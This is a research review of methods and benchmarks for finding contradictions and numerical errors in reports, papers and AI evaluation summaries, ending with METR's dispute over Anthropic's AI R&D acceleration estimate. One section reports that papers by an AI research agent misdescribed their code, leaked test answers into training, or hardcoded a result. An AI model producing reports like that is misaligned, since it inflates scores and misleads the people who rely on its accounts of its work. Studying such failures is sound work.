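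They then tested how well programs could predict the links. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Method | Links within a paper | Links between papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on linking words such as "because" and "despite" | 0.430 | 0.432 |
| SciBERT-based program trained on the links | 0.238 | 0.345 |
| Mistral-7B without examples | 0.090 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B with five similar examples | 0.113 | 0.165 |

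Every method did at least as well between papers as within them, but none compared a claim in one paper with a claim in another. The result is therefore little evidence of how well they would find contradictions between papers. A link "between papers" in this collection connects a passage to a citation such as "Chadwick et al. 1989", and its label comes from the citing paper's annotations.

The simple rule works because authors signal disagreement with words like "but" and "despite", and it requires both passages to be in the same sentence. This makes it poorly suited to finding accidental contradictions, which have no such signal and whose two halves may be pages apart. Even with these signals, attacks were harder to predict than support, partly because they were rarer. Ruosch and colleagues used a small, old language model, Mistral-7B, so its low scores don't show how well current models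 would do.

### One prompt over the whole document

The simplest way to check a document is to give a language model the full text and ask whether the document contradicts itself. GPT-5.2 counted the contradictions in TVIR-Agent's reports this way.

Much of the testing of this design uses ContraDoc, a 2024 collection of 891 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, averaging about 37 sentences each. Of these documents, 449 have one contradictory sentence added, and the other 442 are unchanged. There are eight kinds of contradiction, including negations, mismatched numbers, changed details and changed emotions. In one example of a changed detail, a woman donates a kidney to a stranger in one sentence and to a close friend in another.

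Two newer studies used ContraDoc. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B whether each document contradicts itself and which sentences contradict each other. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on the same documents, along with five decision models, which return a label and its probability instead of writing text. Perplexity's decision model was the best of the five on ContraDoc.

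| Model | Flagged, of documents with a contradiction | Flagged with the right sentence quoted | Flagged, of documents without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 62% | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 54% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, asked to review its answer | 67% | 49% | 14% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 55% | not asked | 5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69% | not asked | 13% |

The third column matters most to someone fixing the document. GPT-4o flagged 76% of the documents that had a contradiction, but for almost a third of those it didn't quote the inserted sentence. Some of these flags were probably lucky guesses, since it also flagged 40% of the documents that had no contradiction. Liu and colleagues asked only for a verdict, so GPT-6 Sol's 69% may include lucky guesses too.

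GPT-6 Sol, which is about two years newer than GPT-4o, raised far fewer false alarms but flagged slightly fewer of the documents that contained a contradiction. The prompts differed, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-6 Sol also had to answer without giving an explanation, and it might do better if it could quote and compare the sentences first.

The model's confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts to check. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues studied, it gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones.

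#### Stopping after one contradiction

A real report can contain several contradictions, but a ContraDoc document has at most one. Tan and colleagues therefore joined pairs of the documents into 224 longer ones, each with two contradictory sentences. They ran GPT-4o several times on each document, took a majority vote on whether it contained a contradiction, and pooled the sentences GPT-4o had quoted.

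GPT-4o flagged 88% of the joined documents but quoted both contradictory sentences in only 4.6%. With the same method, it had found the right sentence in 55.6% of the original documents. If it had searched each half of a joined document equally well, it would have found both sentences about 31% of the time (0.556 × 0.556), so it seems to have stopped after finding one contradiction.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because asking for a list of "mutually contradictory sentences" sounds like asking for one contradiction. A prompt that asks for every contradiction separately might do better, but the list from a single request may still be incomplete.

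Tan and colleagues address this by deleting the quoted sentences and asking again until the model finds nothing more. With this method, GPT-4o found the right sentence in 63% of the original documents, up from 54%. But it also quoted more than six sentences per flagged document, up from about two. Asking it at the end to keep only the truly inconsistent sentences cut that number back to about two, but also lowered the share of documents in which it found the right sentence to 57%.

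### Thirteen contradictions in cancer papers

Ordinary papers also contradict themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) tested models' ability to detect these contradictions in 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. A clinician-scientist in training read the papers and found 13 contradictions, which the research team then discussed.

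Four models received each full paper with a long questionnaire that included a question about contradictions. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of the 13 contradictions, and only in one instance. The models then received only the passages, tables or figures that contained each contradiction.

| Model | Found in the full papers | Found in the relevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
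| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | no result (technical failure) |

One of the contradictions involved a picture of an electrophoresis gel, which shows molecules separated by size. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted the picture correctly. All three models missed a contradiction about which kind of mouse the researchers used.

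This comes closest to directly comparing the two designs, because giving the model only the relevant passages simulates a perfect candidate search. The models recognized nearly all of these contradictions when given those passages, but found hardly any when they had to search for them. Hossain and Karmaker saw a similar drop when models had to search whole texts instead of judging supplied pairs.

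The researchers blame the models' limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). That can't literally be the cause, since they chose models whose windows could hold a paper and the questionnaire. Models may use long texts less well than short ones, but the tests also differed in two other ways. In the full-paper test, contradictions were one topic among dozens, and a model with a single task might search more thoroughly. In the other test, every passage contained a contradiction, so the models were given its rough location. That test also couldn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms on passages without contradictions.

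The score of one in 13 also understates GPT-5's performance. In the full papers, it found five real contradictions that the human reader had missed, and it reported two false ones. So six of its eight flags were correct (75%), and it found six of at least 18 real contradictions (at most 33%), while the human reader found 13. A person and a model may therefore catch different errors, and a test that treats the person's list as complete will count some correct flags as false alarms.

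GPT-5 Nano flagged four false contradictions, including ones in sample sizes and in a table of counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged one, in subgroup numbers that supposedly did not add up, although its own output showed that they did. A simple calculation in code would have caught that mistake.

### Extracting passages first: ConStory-Checker

The other design breaks the document into claims or passages and then compares them. A close working example is ConStory-Checker, which was built to find contradictions in long stories written by AI (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Stories*). (This Li is not the lead author of the lung cancer study.) ConStory-Checker runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and has four steps.

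1. **Extract.** The model goes through the story with a separate prompt for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules and places of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. It picks out passages that could be part of a contradiction.
2. **Pair.** It compares the extracted passages two at a time and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. **Explain.** For each contradiction, it records the reasoning, the two quotations and the type of error.
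4. **Report.** It writes the results to a structured file that gives the exact position of each quotation, so that a reader can look it up.

The prompts for the first step already require the conflicting passage and its location. The model therefore has to detect most contradictions while processing the whole story, and the second step mainly checks the ones it found. ConStory-Checker thus mixes the two designs. A purely pairwise check would extract every claim, suspicious or not, and look for contradictions only when comparing the claims.

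#### The validation

To test ConStory-Checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each of five categories. ConStory-Checker flagged 622 errors, 550 of them deliberate, which gave it a precision of 88.4%, a recall of 55.0% and an F1 of 0.678.

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Factual details | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| Characters | 96.0% | 60.5% |
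| Timeline | 81.6% | 60.0% |
| World | 91.2% | 57.0% |
| Narrative style | 92.1% | 35.0% |

The rows for factual details and timeline are the most relevant to research reports. They cover conflicting numbers, names, dates and durations, which also occur in reports. Other error types, such as a forgotten magical ability or a sudden change of tone, have no real equivalent in reports.

Precision may be higher than 88.4%, because any flag that didn't match a deliberate error counted as false, and the Qwen3 model probably made some errors of its own. ConStory-Checker raised 72 of these unmatched flags, or 0.36 per story. On stories by GPT-5, which averaged about 9,000 words, it raised only 0.09 flags per story in total, so it raised at most 0.09 false alarms per story. Precision would be lower on texts with fewer errors than the stories with deliberate errors, which had five each.

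Two professional writers of web novels checked the same stories and found far fewer errors. The paper's text gives their F1 as 0.281, with 171 errors found, but a table gives 0.229, with an average of 138.5 errors found. The writers earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they can't have read very closely, and their scores are a poor estimate of what careful readers could find.

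#### How far apart the two halves are

ConStory-Checker also recorded where contradictions occurred in stories written by many models. Passages with conflicting dates were on average 29.7% of the story's length apart, compared with 23.8% for conflicting numbers and 31.0% for contradictory geography. These averages cover only the contradictions the program found, and it may miss distant ones more often than close ones.

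If reports are similar, two contradictory claims in a 10,000-word report will often be 2,000 to 3,000 words apart. Checking one section at a time would miss many of these contradictions, although each request would be shorter and easier for the model. Extracting the claims avoids this problem because a program can pair any two of them, wherever they appear in the report.

Li and colleagues found another signal that could help select pairs. As a model writes, it assigns probabilities to possible next words, and entropy measures how evenly it spreads them. In stories by two Qwen3 models, entropy was on average 12% and 19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the text as a whole. A developer with access to these probabilities could check the high-entropy passages first. But individual contradictions may not follow the average, and nobody has reported how many would be found by checking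 only high-entropy passages.

### Errors inserted into AI papers

The largest test on research papers is the Contradiction Benchmark, which Teo, Yamada and colleagues presented in their paper *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026). They wanted to measure whether AI systems that review papers can find errors, rather than how closely their reviews resemble human ones. They took 257 papers from five AI conferences held in 2024 and 2025.

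At first they picked random sentences and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the surrounding paragraphs to create contradictions. Some of the resulting errors changed a claim in the abstract and others a trivial detail, so they added a way to grade them:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns a paper into a network of claims, evidence, methods, experimental details and theorems, with a quotation for each item.
2. Main claims get a distance of 0. The distance of any other item is the number of links on the shortest path from it to a main claim.
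3. The program picks one item at each distance and replaces its text with a contradiction. Each replacement goes into a separate copy of the paper.

A paper whose most distant item is four links away therefore yields five copies (distances 0 to 4), each with one error. The benchmark has 1,164 errors in total.

Teo and colleagues' own system, Multi-Layered Review, performed best of those tested. In the benchmark test, Claude Sonnet 4 read up to ten pages of a paper's main text three times, once to outline it, once to take detailed and critical notes, and once to write the review. It wrote four reviews of each paper, and an error counted as found if any of them identified it.

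The system found more than 70% of the errors in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system. Part of the advantage came from the model, since an older system also improved considerably when Teo and colleagues switched it from GPT to Claude. All the systems were worse at finding errors further from the main claims, so a wrong number in a minor table is more likely to go unnoticed than an error in a paper's conclusions.

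The true share for main claims may be higher than the score, because o3, the model that judged whether each review had identified the error, recognized only 86.8% of correct detections in a check. If that rate applies to main claims, a score of 70% corresponds to a true share of about 81%. However, the score measures only recall, so wrong criticisms don't lower it, and four reviews can contain more of them than one.

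### Errors in withdrawn papers

Teo and colleagues also tested the systems on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, each with a comment stating the reason. Multi-Layered Review identified the exact error stated in 16% of the papers, or 26% if similar criticisms also count. The other systems reached at most 9% and 18%, respectively.

Teo and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between this result and the benchmark. Artificial errors are probably easier to find, and the systems were designed for machine learning papers, while most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics.

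There is good evidence that inserted errors can be easier to detect than real ones. When someone changes one sentence in a finished paper, the text that supported the original sentence stays in place and contradicts the new one. An author who makes a real mistake usually believes it, and may repeat it in the tables, discussion and abstract, leaving the paper consistent.

ContraDoc includes some contradictions created by adding a sentence to a document and others created by replacing one. GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of the added sentences but only 53% of the replacements, and Perplexity's decision model caught 91% and 32%. A likely reason is that an added sentence leaves the statement it contradicts in the text, whereas a replacement can remove the clearest evidence against it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of contradiction they contain. GPT-6 Sol caught 90% of negations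 and mismatched numbers but only 40% of changed opinions and emotions.

Odd wording can also make an inserted error easier to spot. Human raters checked 50 errors from the Contradiction Benchmark and found that 34% didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Real errors also tend to be harder to spot because the author has read the text at least once and removed many of the easy ones.

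But much of the gap has causes other than the systems' ability to find contradictions. Many withdrawn papers don't contradict themselves. If a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) is false and the rest of the proof relies on it, the sentences may all be consistent with one another, and only someone who checks the mathematics will find the error. The comments can also be too vague to match. One comment was only that Lemma 9 was flawed, and a review that described the algorithm in Lemma 9 as unconvincing did not count as an exact match. Finally, the system reads at most ten pages of main text, so it can't find an error that appears only later in a long proof.

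The 16% is therefore not an estimate of recall for natural contradictions. The cancer papers give more direct evidence, though from only 13 cases. Most of the natural contradictions in those papers were easy to recognize once a model saw the right passages, but finding those passages was difficult.

Contradictions in AI-written reports are probably more like inserted contradictions than false lemmas are. For example, when two sections give different sales figures, nobody has adjusted either section to fit the other. This is an inference, since none of these tests used AI-written research reports. It also doesn't apply to a mistake that an agent repeats in every section, which can't be found by checking the report against itself.

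### How many false alarms a report would produce

In this invented example, a report makes 120 claims, and five pairs of them contradict each other. A program detects 80% of the contradictory pairs it compares and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. It can compare all 7,140 pairs, or first select 300 that include 90% of the contradictory ones.

| Hypothetical report with 120 claims | All 7,140 pairs | 300 selected pairs |
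|---|---|---|
| Real contradictions compared | 5 | 4.5 |
| Correct flags | 4 | 3.6 |
| False flags | about 71 | about 3 |
| Precision | 5% | 55% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% |

Checking only the selected pairs loses less than half a contradiction on average and removes 68 false flags. At two minutes per flag, a reader would need 13 minutes to check the flags from the selected pairs and about two and a half hours to check those from all pairs, which few people would finish.

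The advantage could be smaller with real text, because selected pairs are harder to judge. If the program wrongly flagged 3% of them instead of 1%, there would be about nine false flags and precision would drop to 29%. The assumption that 90% of the contradictions are kept may also be optimistic, since similarity search kept only 80% in Hossain and Karmaker's test.

Without selection, the program would need a much lower false-alarm rate. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only four of the 7,135 other pairs, or about one in 1,800. Computing cost is less of an obstacle. If each comparison took 300 input tokens and 50 output tokens, all 7,140 would cost about $8 at the prices Liu and colleagues list for GPT-6 Sol.

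Checking the whole document with a single prompt may raise fewer false alarms than either version. GPT-6 Sol flagged 13% of the ContraDoc documents that had no inserted contradiction. A document of 37 sentences contains 666 pairs, so this is equivalent to wrongly flagging about one pair in 4,800. At the same rate, it would raise one or two false alarms on the 120 claims. This comparison is rough, because a model that reads a whole document doesn't judge each pair separately. It also leaves out the design's main weakness, which is that models miss more contradictions as texts get longer.

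For a report that matters, it therefore makes sense to run both checks and show a person the flags from each. The pairwise check covers claims that are far apart, and the whole-document prompt might catch errors that involve more than two claims, such as percentages that add up to 106%. A sensible prompt would ask the model to list every contradiction and quote both passages.

The number of flags does not measure a report's quality. In the example with 300 selected pairs, the faulty report would get between six and seven flags on average, and a report with no contradictions would still get three. Someone has to read the quoted passages to tell the two reports apart.

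## Checking evaluation results against each other and against the data

Most claims in an evaluation summary are numbers, such as the share of test questions that a model answered correctly. A program can compare numbers exactly and do arithmetic on them, so checking them depends less on a language model's judgment than comparing medical conclusions does. But the program first has to work out which numbers measure the same thing.

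### Turning results into records

A record stores one result in a fixed set of fields. The table shows three records from an invented evaluation summary. Y 2.1 is the model, and Test Z is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

| Field | Overview | Results table | Later section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Y 2.1 | Y 2.1 | Y 2.1 |
| Benchmark | Test Z | Test Z | Test Z |
| Subset | All 250 questions | All 250 questions | All 250 questions |
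| Tools allowed | None | None | None |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Metric | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered correctly | Questions with at least one correct attempt |
| Value | 62.4% | 64.2% | 78.8% |
| Test date | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |

The program compares two values only if all the other fields match. The overview and the results table match on everything except the value, so they are inconsistent, and at least one of them is wrong. Someone may have swapped two digits. The 78.8% doesn't conflict with either number, because the model had five attempts at each question and needed only one to be right. A program given only the sentences "Y 2.1 scored 62.4% on Test Z" and "Y 2.1 scored 78.8% on Test Z" could reasonably flag them.

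Comparing two scores requires knowing the metric as well as the number of attempts. A "five-attempt score" can also be the average of five attempts, which should be close to the one-attempt score, or the score of the model's most common answer among the five.

Summaries rarely state every field each time they give a number. When two numbers differ and a field is missing, the program should report the pair as possibly inconsistent and name the missing field. Treating an empty field as a match would flag many pairs that differ only in an unstated condition, while treating it as a mismatch would mean almost never checking the overview, where a wrong number misleads the most readers. The program should also allow for rounding. "62%" can stand for anything from 61.5% to 62.5%, so it agrees with 62.4%.

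Some missing fields have a default value given elsewhere in the document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says near the start that all results come from the final versions of the two models unless it specifies otherwise. A program that reads a score nearly 300 pages later needs that rule to fill in the model version.

The recorded model version also has to be exact. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. A program that recorded both as "Claude 5" would report contradictions that don't exist.

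Benchmark names can cause the same problem. Anthropic has an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company renamed this version to distinguish it from the public one. Until then, a program that matched benchmarks by name could have compared scores from two different indexes.

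### Impossible percentages

The records don't show which of the conflicting scores, 62.4% and 64.2%, is wrong, but arithmetic can, without a language model. On 250 questions marked right or wrong, each correct answer adds 0.4 percentage points. A model with 156 correct answers scores 62.4%, while 160 correct answers give 64.0% and 161 give 64.4%. No number of correct answers gives 64.2%, so the 64.2% in the results table is wrong.

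This is the GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in *The GRIM Test* (2017) to check averages in psychology papers. For a score of p percent on n questions, it has two steps:

1. Calculate n × p / 100 and take the whole numbers just below and just above it.
2. Divide each by n and round to the precision of the reported score. If neither gives p, the score is impossible.

For example, a score of 71.3% on 40 questions would require 28.52 correct answers. Since 28 correct is 70% and 29 is 72.5%, no model can score 71.3% in a single run.

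Brown and Heathers applied the test to psychology articles and found 71 that reported enough detail to check. About half of these contained at least one impossible average, and more than a fifth contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine, all of which had at least one reporting error. The 71 articles aren't a random sample of psychology, because the test works only on small samples of whole-number data.

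The size limit also applies to benchmarks. If a score has one decimal place, a random wrong value has a roughly n in 1,000 chance of being possible on a benchmark with n questions, so the test would catch about 96% of such errors on 40 questions, 75% on 250 and 50% on 500. On 1,000 or more questions, every value is possible and the test can't detect any of these errors. If Test Z had contained 500 questions, both scores would have passed, because they would match 312 and 321 correct answers.

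Some scoring methods also make "impossible" values possible:

- **Averaging over runs.** Four runs on 40 questions produce 160 marked answers, and 114 correct is 71.25%, which rounds up to 71.3%. Over five runs, however, 71.3% is still impossible, because 142 of 200 is 71.0% and 143 is 71.5%.
- **Partial credit.** With half marks, a model can get 28.5 points out of 40, which is also 71.25%.
- **Weighting.** A developer may average the scores for several categories of question instead of counting all questions equally.
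- **Dropped questions.** If the developer removed faulty questions, n is smaller than the published size of the benchmark.

An impossible score is therefore a reason to ask how the developer calculated it, not proof of a mistake. In the invented summary, 64.2% could be an average over five runs, since 802 correct out of 1,250 is 64.16%. The error would then be in the field that gives the number of attempts, not in the score.

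Other sums can provide further evidence. Suppose a later table splits Test Z into 150 easy questions, on which the model scored 70.0%, and 100 hard ones, on which it scored 51.0%. The model then got 105 easy questions and 51 hard ones right, or 156 of 250, which again supports the 62.4% in the overview. Checks like this can catch errors that involve three or more numbers, such as the household shares that added up to more than 100%.

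### Recomputing p-values

Statcheck, a program by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, does a similar job for significance tests. Psychologists usually report the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value. The first two determine the third, so statcheck finds results written in the standard format, recalculates the p-value and compares it with the reported one.

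In an invented example, a paper reports "t(28) = 1.80, p = .04" as a significant result. A t of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.083, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The reported p-value may come from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only and halves the p-value to about 0.04. In that case the number is right, but the paper needs to report that the test was one-sided.

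In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016), Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. They report that half of the articles with these p-values had at least one that didn't match its test. In about one article in eight, a mismatch might have changed the conclusion.

Thomas Schmidt objected in 2016 that statcheck flags p-values that authors have properly adjusted, for instance because they ran many tests, and that it misses results in formats it can't read. Nuijten and colleagues then compared statcheck with manual checks and put its accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. That comparison covers only results statcheck can read, so it doesn't answer the objection about formats.

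The format is the main obstacle to using statcheck on AI evaluations, where a margin of error is more common than a t-test. A program can recalculate some margins in the same way. For a single run with a share of correct answers s on n questions, the standard error is

**√(s × (1 − s) / n)**

A score of 62.4% on 250 questions has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. If the summary gives a margin of 2 points, that margin may be wrong, or it may describe something else, such as the spread between repeated runs.

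### Corrections to two system cards

Anthropic's two system cards each begin with a list of corrections. Together, the lists provide a small sample of errors in real evaluation summaries. The first four errors in the table are from the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the last two are from the card for Mythos Preview.

| Error that Anthropic corrected | What a checker would need to find it |
|---|---|
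| The executive summary rated alignment risk "low", but Section 2.4 rated it "very low" | The card alone |
| Figures in three sections had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable" | The card alone, if the text names the right model |
| The text named "max" as the best effort level on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, instead of "high" | The card alone, if it gives the score for each level |
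| The text described a change in the grading of BenchCAD, but the published scores came from runs without the change | The code or logs of those runs |
| A quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 appeared as one from Mythos Preview | The original conversation |
| Findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, did not match the latest version of its report | The Eleos report |

The first error shows an advantage of comparing records instead of sentences. A risk that is very low is also low, so an NLI model could reasonably classify one statement as entailing the other. A program that records both as ratings of the same risk would detect that the ratings differ. Anthropic corrected the error 16 days after publishing the card.

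These are only the errors someone noticed, so they don't show how common each type is. But three of the six can't be caught by comparing parts of the card with each other.

One reason is that a wrong statement can be consistent with everything else in the document. If a developer takes a score from the wrong run, or from a source that is wrong or out of date, and copies it into the overview, the table and the conclusion, all three will agree. The GRIM test might still catch the error on a small benchmark, but only if the score is impossible given the benchmark's size.

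Omitted results are even harder to detect. If a developer runs 12 benchmarks and reports only the best 9 results, the summary contains no false or conflicting claims. A program could detect the omission only if another passage mentioned 12 benchmarks or if it had a list of the planned tests.

A conclusion can also go beyond its evidence without contradicting it. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR criticized a staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things. A conclusion based on a weak survey may still be true and consistent with everything else in the report.

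### Comparing AI-written papers with their code

To find errors that are consistent throughout a text, a checker has to compare the text with what it describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that compares papers written by AI research agents with the code and experiments behind them.

ReAgent first extracts the paper's claims into records much like the ones above, with the dataset, metric, settings, reported result and place in the paper. It then finds the code for each claim and checks whether the code does what the paper describes. Finally, it runs the experiments and compares the results with the reported ones. It is allowed to fix small problems, such as a wrong file path, but not to change the method.

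The papers came from AutoSOTA, an automated research system that has released 188 sets of reports and code. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of these, nearly half, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. For the remaining 96, three Claude models looked for problems in the code, and three of the researchers verified what the models found. The researchers also rechecked the projects where the models had found nothing.

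They found that 28 of the 96 projects had at least one mismatch between the paper and the code. In ten, the method in the code differed substantially from the one in the paper. In seven, information about the test answers had leaked into training or tuning, which can inflate a score. Only one had a result typed directly into the code instead of computed.

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and with Static-Audit, which they adapted from an earlier tool for finding flaws in automated research. All three ran on GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and cover only the step that reads the code without running it.

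| Method | Flagged, of 28 projects with a mismatch | Flagged, of 68 without | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 30% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% |

Since 29% of the projects had a mismatch, flagging projects at random would also give a precision of 29%. Codex's flags were therefore no better than chance at identifying faulty projects, and Static-Audit flagged nearly everything. ReAgent did much better, but it still flagged about one in four of the projects counted as sound. Some of those flags may be right, because the researchers and the Claude models could both have missed some mismatches.

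Running the code is a separate test. According to the researchers' own audit, 33 of the 96 projects reproduced their reported numbers. The other 63 did not necessarily report false results, since missing files or broken code stopped many experiments from running. In one project, ReAgent got an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, but it could run only the last stage because the file meant to hold the trained model contained a web page. ReAgent correctly labelled the result "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

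In eight of the 33 projects, the numbers were reproducible but the paper misdescribed the work. Rerunning the experiments alone would have missed the problem in all eight, whereas ReAgent caught seven by reading the code. Another paper credited an improvement to one statistical technique when the code used a different one.

Nobody ran a contradiction check on the text of these papers. It would probably have found few of the 28 mismatches, because a paper is unlikely to mention that test answers leaked or that its code doesn't use the method it describes. The figures also come from a single research system and may not hold for others.

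*Dude* (2026) describes a similar checker, which compares each description in a paper with the code and labels it as matched, partial, mismatch or unfound. It also has a stage that starts from the code, which could help find omissions, because a program that starts from the paper can't look for something the paper leaves out.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

It can be hard to decide whether two documents contradict each other, as a dispute from 2026 shows. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that included an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reviewed that part of the report in November and thought it had understated the acceleration.

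Anthropic's public report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The factor matters because Anthropic's threshold for this kind of risk was twice the pace of progress without AI, according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

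On their face, these statements don't contradict each other. Anthropic estimated that it had not reached the threshold, and METR thought it might have. Both can be reasonable readings of uncertain evidence, and METR's statement would be true even if the real factor were 1.8. Anthropic and METR do disagree about how much confidence the evidence allowed. A program might flag the two statements under Alamri and Stevenson's looser definition, which only requires that two claims be unlikely to both be true.

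METR's criticism depended on a private version of the report. By Brinsa's account, that version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This is consistent with the public wording, "less than two", but METR argued that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

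So the public report mainly left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. A program with only the public report could not have found this omission. A program that compared the public and private versions could have flagged the two sentences about a factor of two for a person to read, though they don't necessarily contradict each other.

METR also published a longer study the same day, and its headline figure is easy to mistake for a direct refutation of the August report. The study estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That differs from the August claim in at least three fields:

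- **Date.** The estimate is for October, after Anthropic had developed newer models.
- **Baseline.** Anthropic compared its pace with research without AI. METR compared it with an earlier period in which researchers already had some help from AI.
- **Cause.** METR's figure covers acceleration from any cause, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI.

The last two differences affect the factor in opposite ways. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, which is below the threshold of two. The factor would be higher if it were measured against research with no AI at all. The two headline figures are therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold in August.

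Other figures from the same debate also look contradictory until someone fills in the fields. The table combines figures from Brinsa, Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) and Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

| Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 | How much faster staff thought the best internal model made their own work, in informal polls |
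| About 2 | The overall judgment of most of the METR team for October 2026 |
| 1.97 | One leading indicator in the private August report |
| 1.9 | Growth of Anthropic's in-house benchmark index after October 2025, compared with before |
| 1.7 | An earlier estimate based on fewer of Anthropic's internal models |
| 1.4 | An estimate that includes models from other companies |

None of the 15 pairs among the six figures is a contradiction, but a program that grouped claims by "Anthropic" and "acceleration" could flag every pair. The eight fields used for Test Z aren't enough here either, because changing only the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can change the 1.9 figure to anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. The record also needs a field for the method of analysis.

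News reports omitted some of these details. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story on Scripps News, described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's baseline was a 19-month period that ended about a year earlier, and its estimate applied to well-specified tasks. An AI-written report that cited both METR and the story could therefore give two different baselines for the same finding.

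Readers can check the wording of these claims but not most of the data behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.
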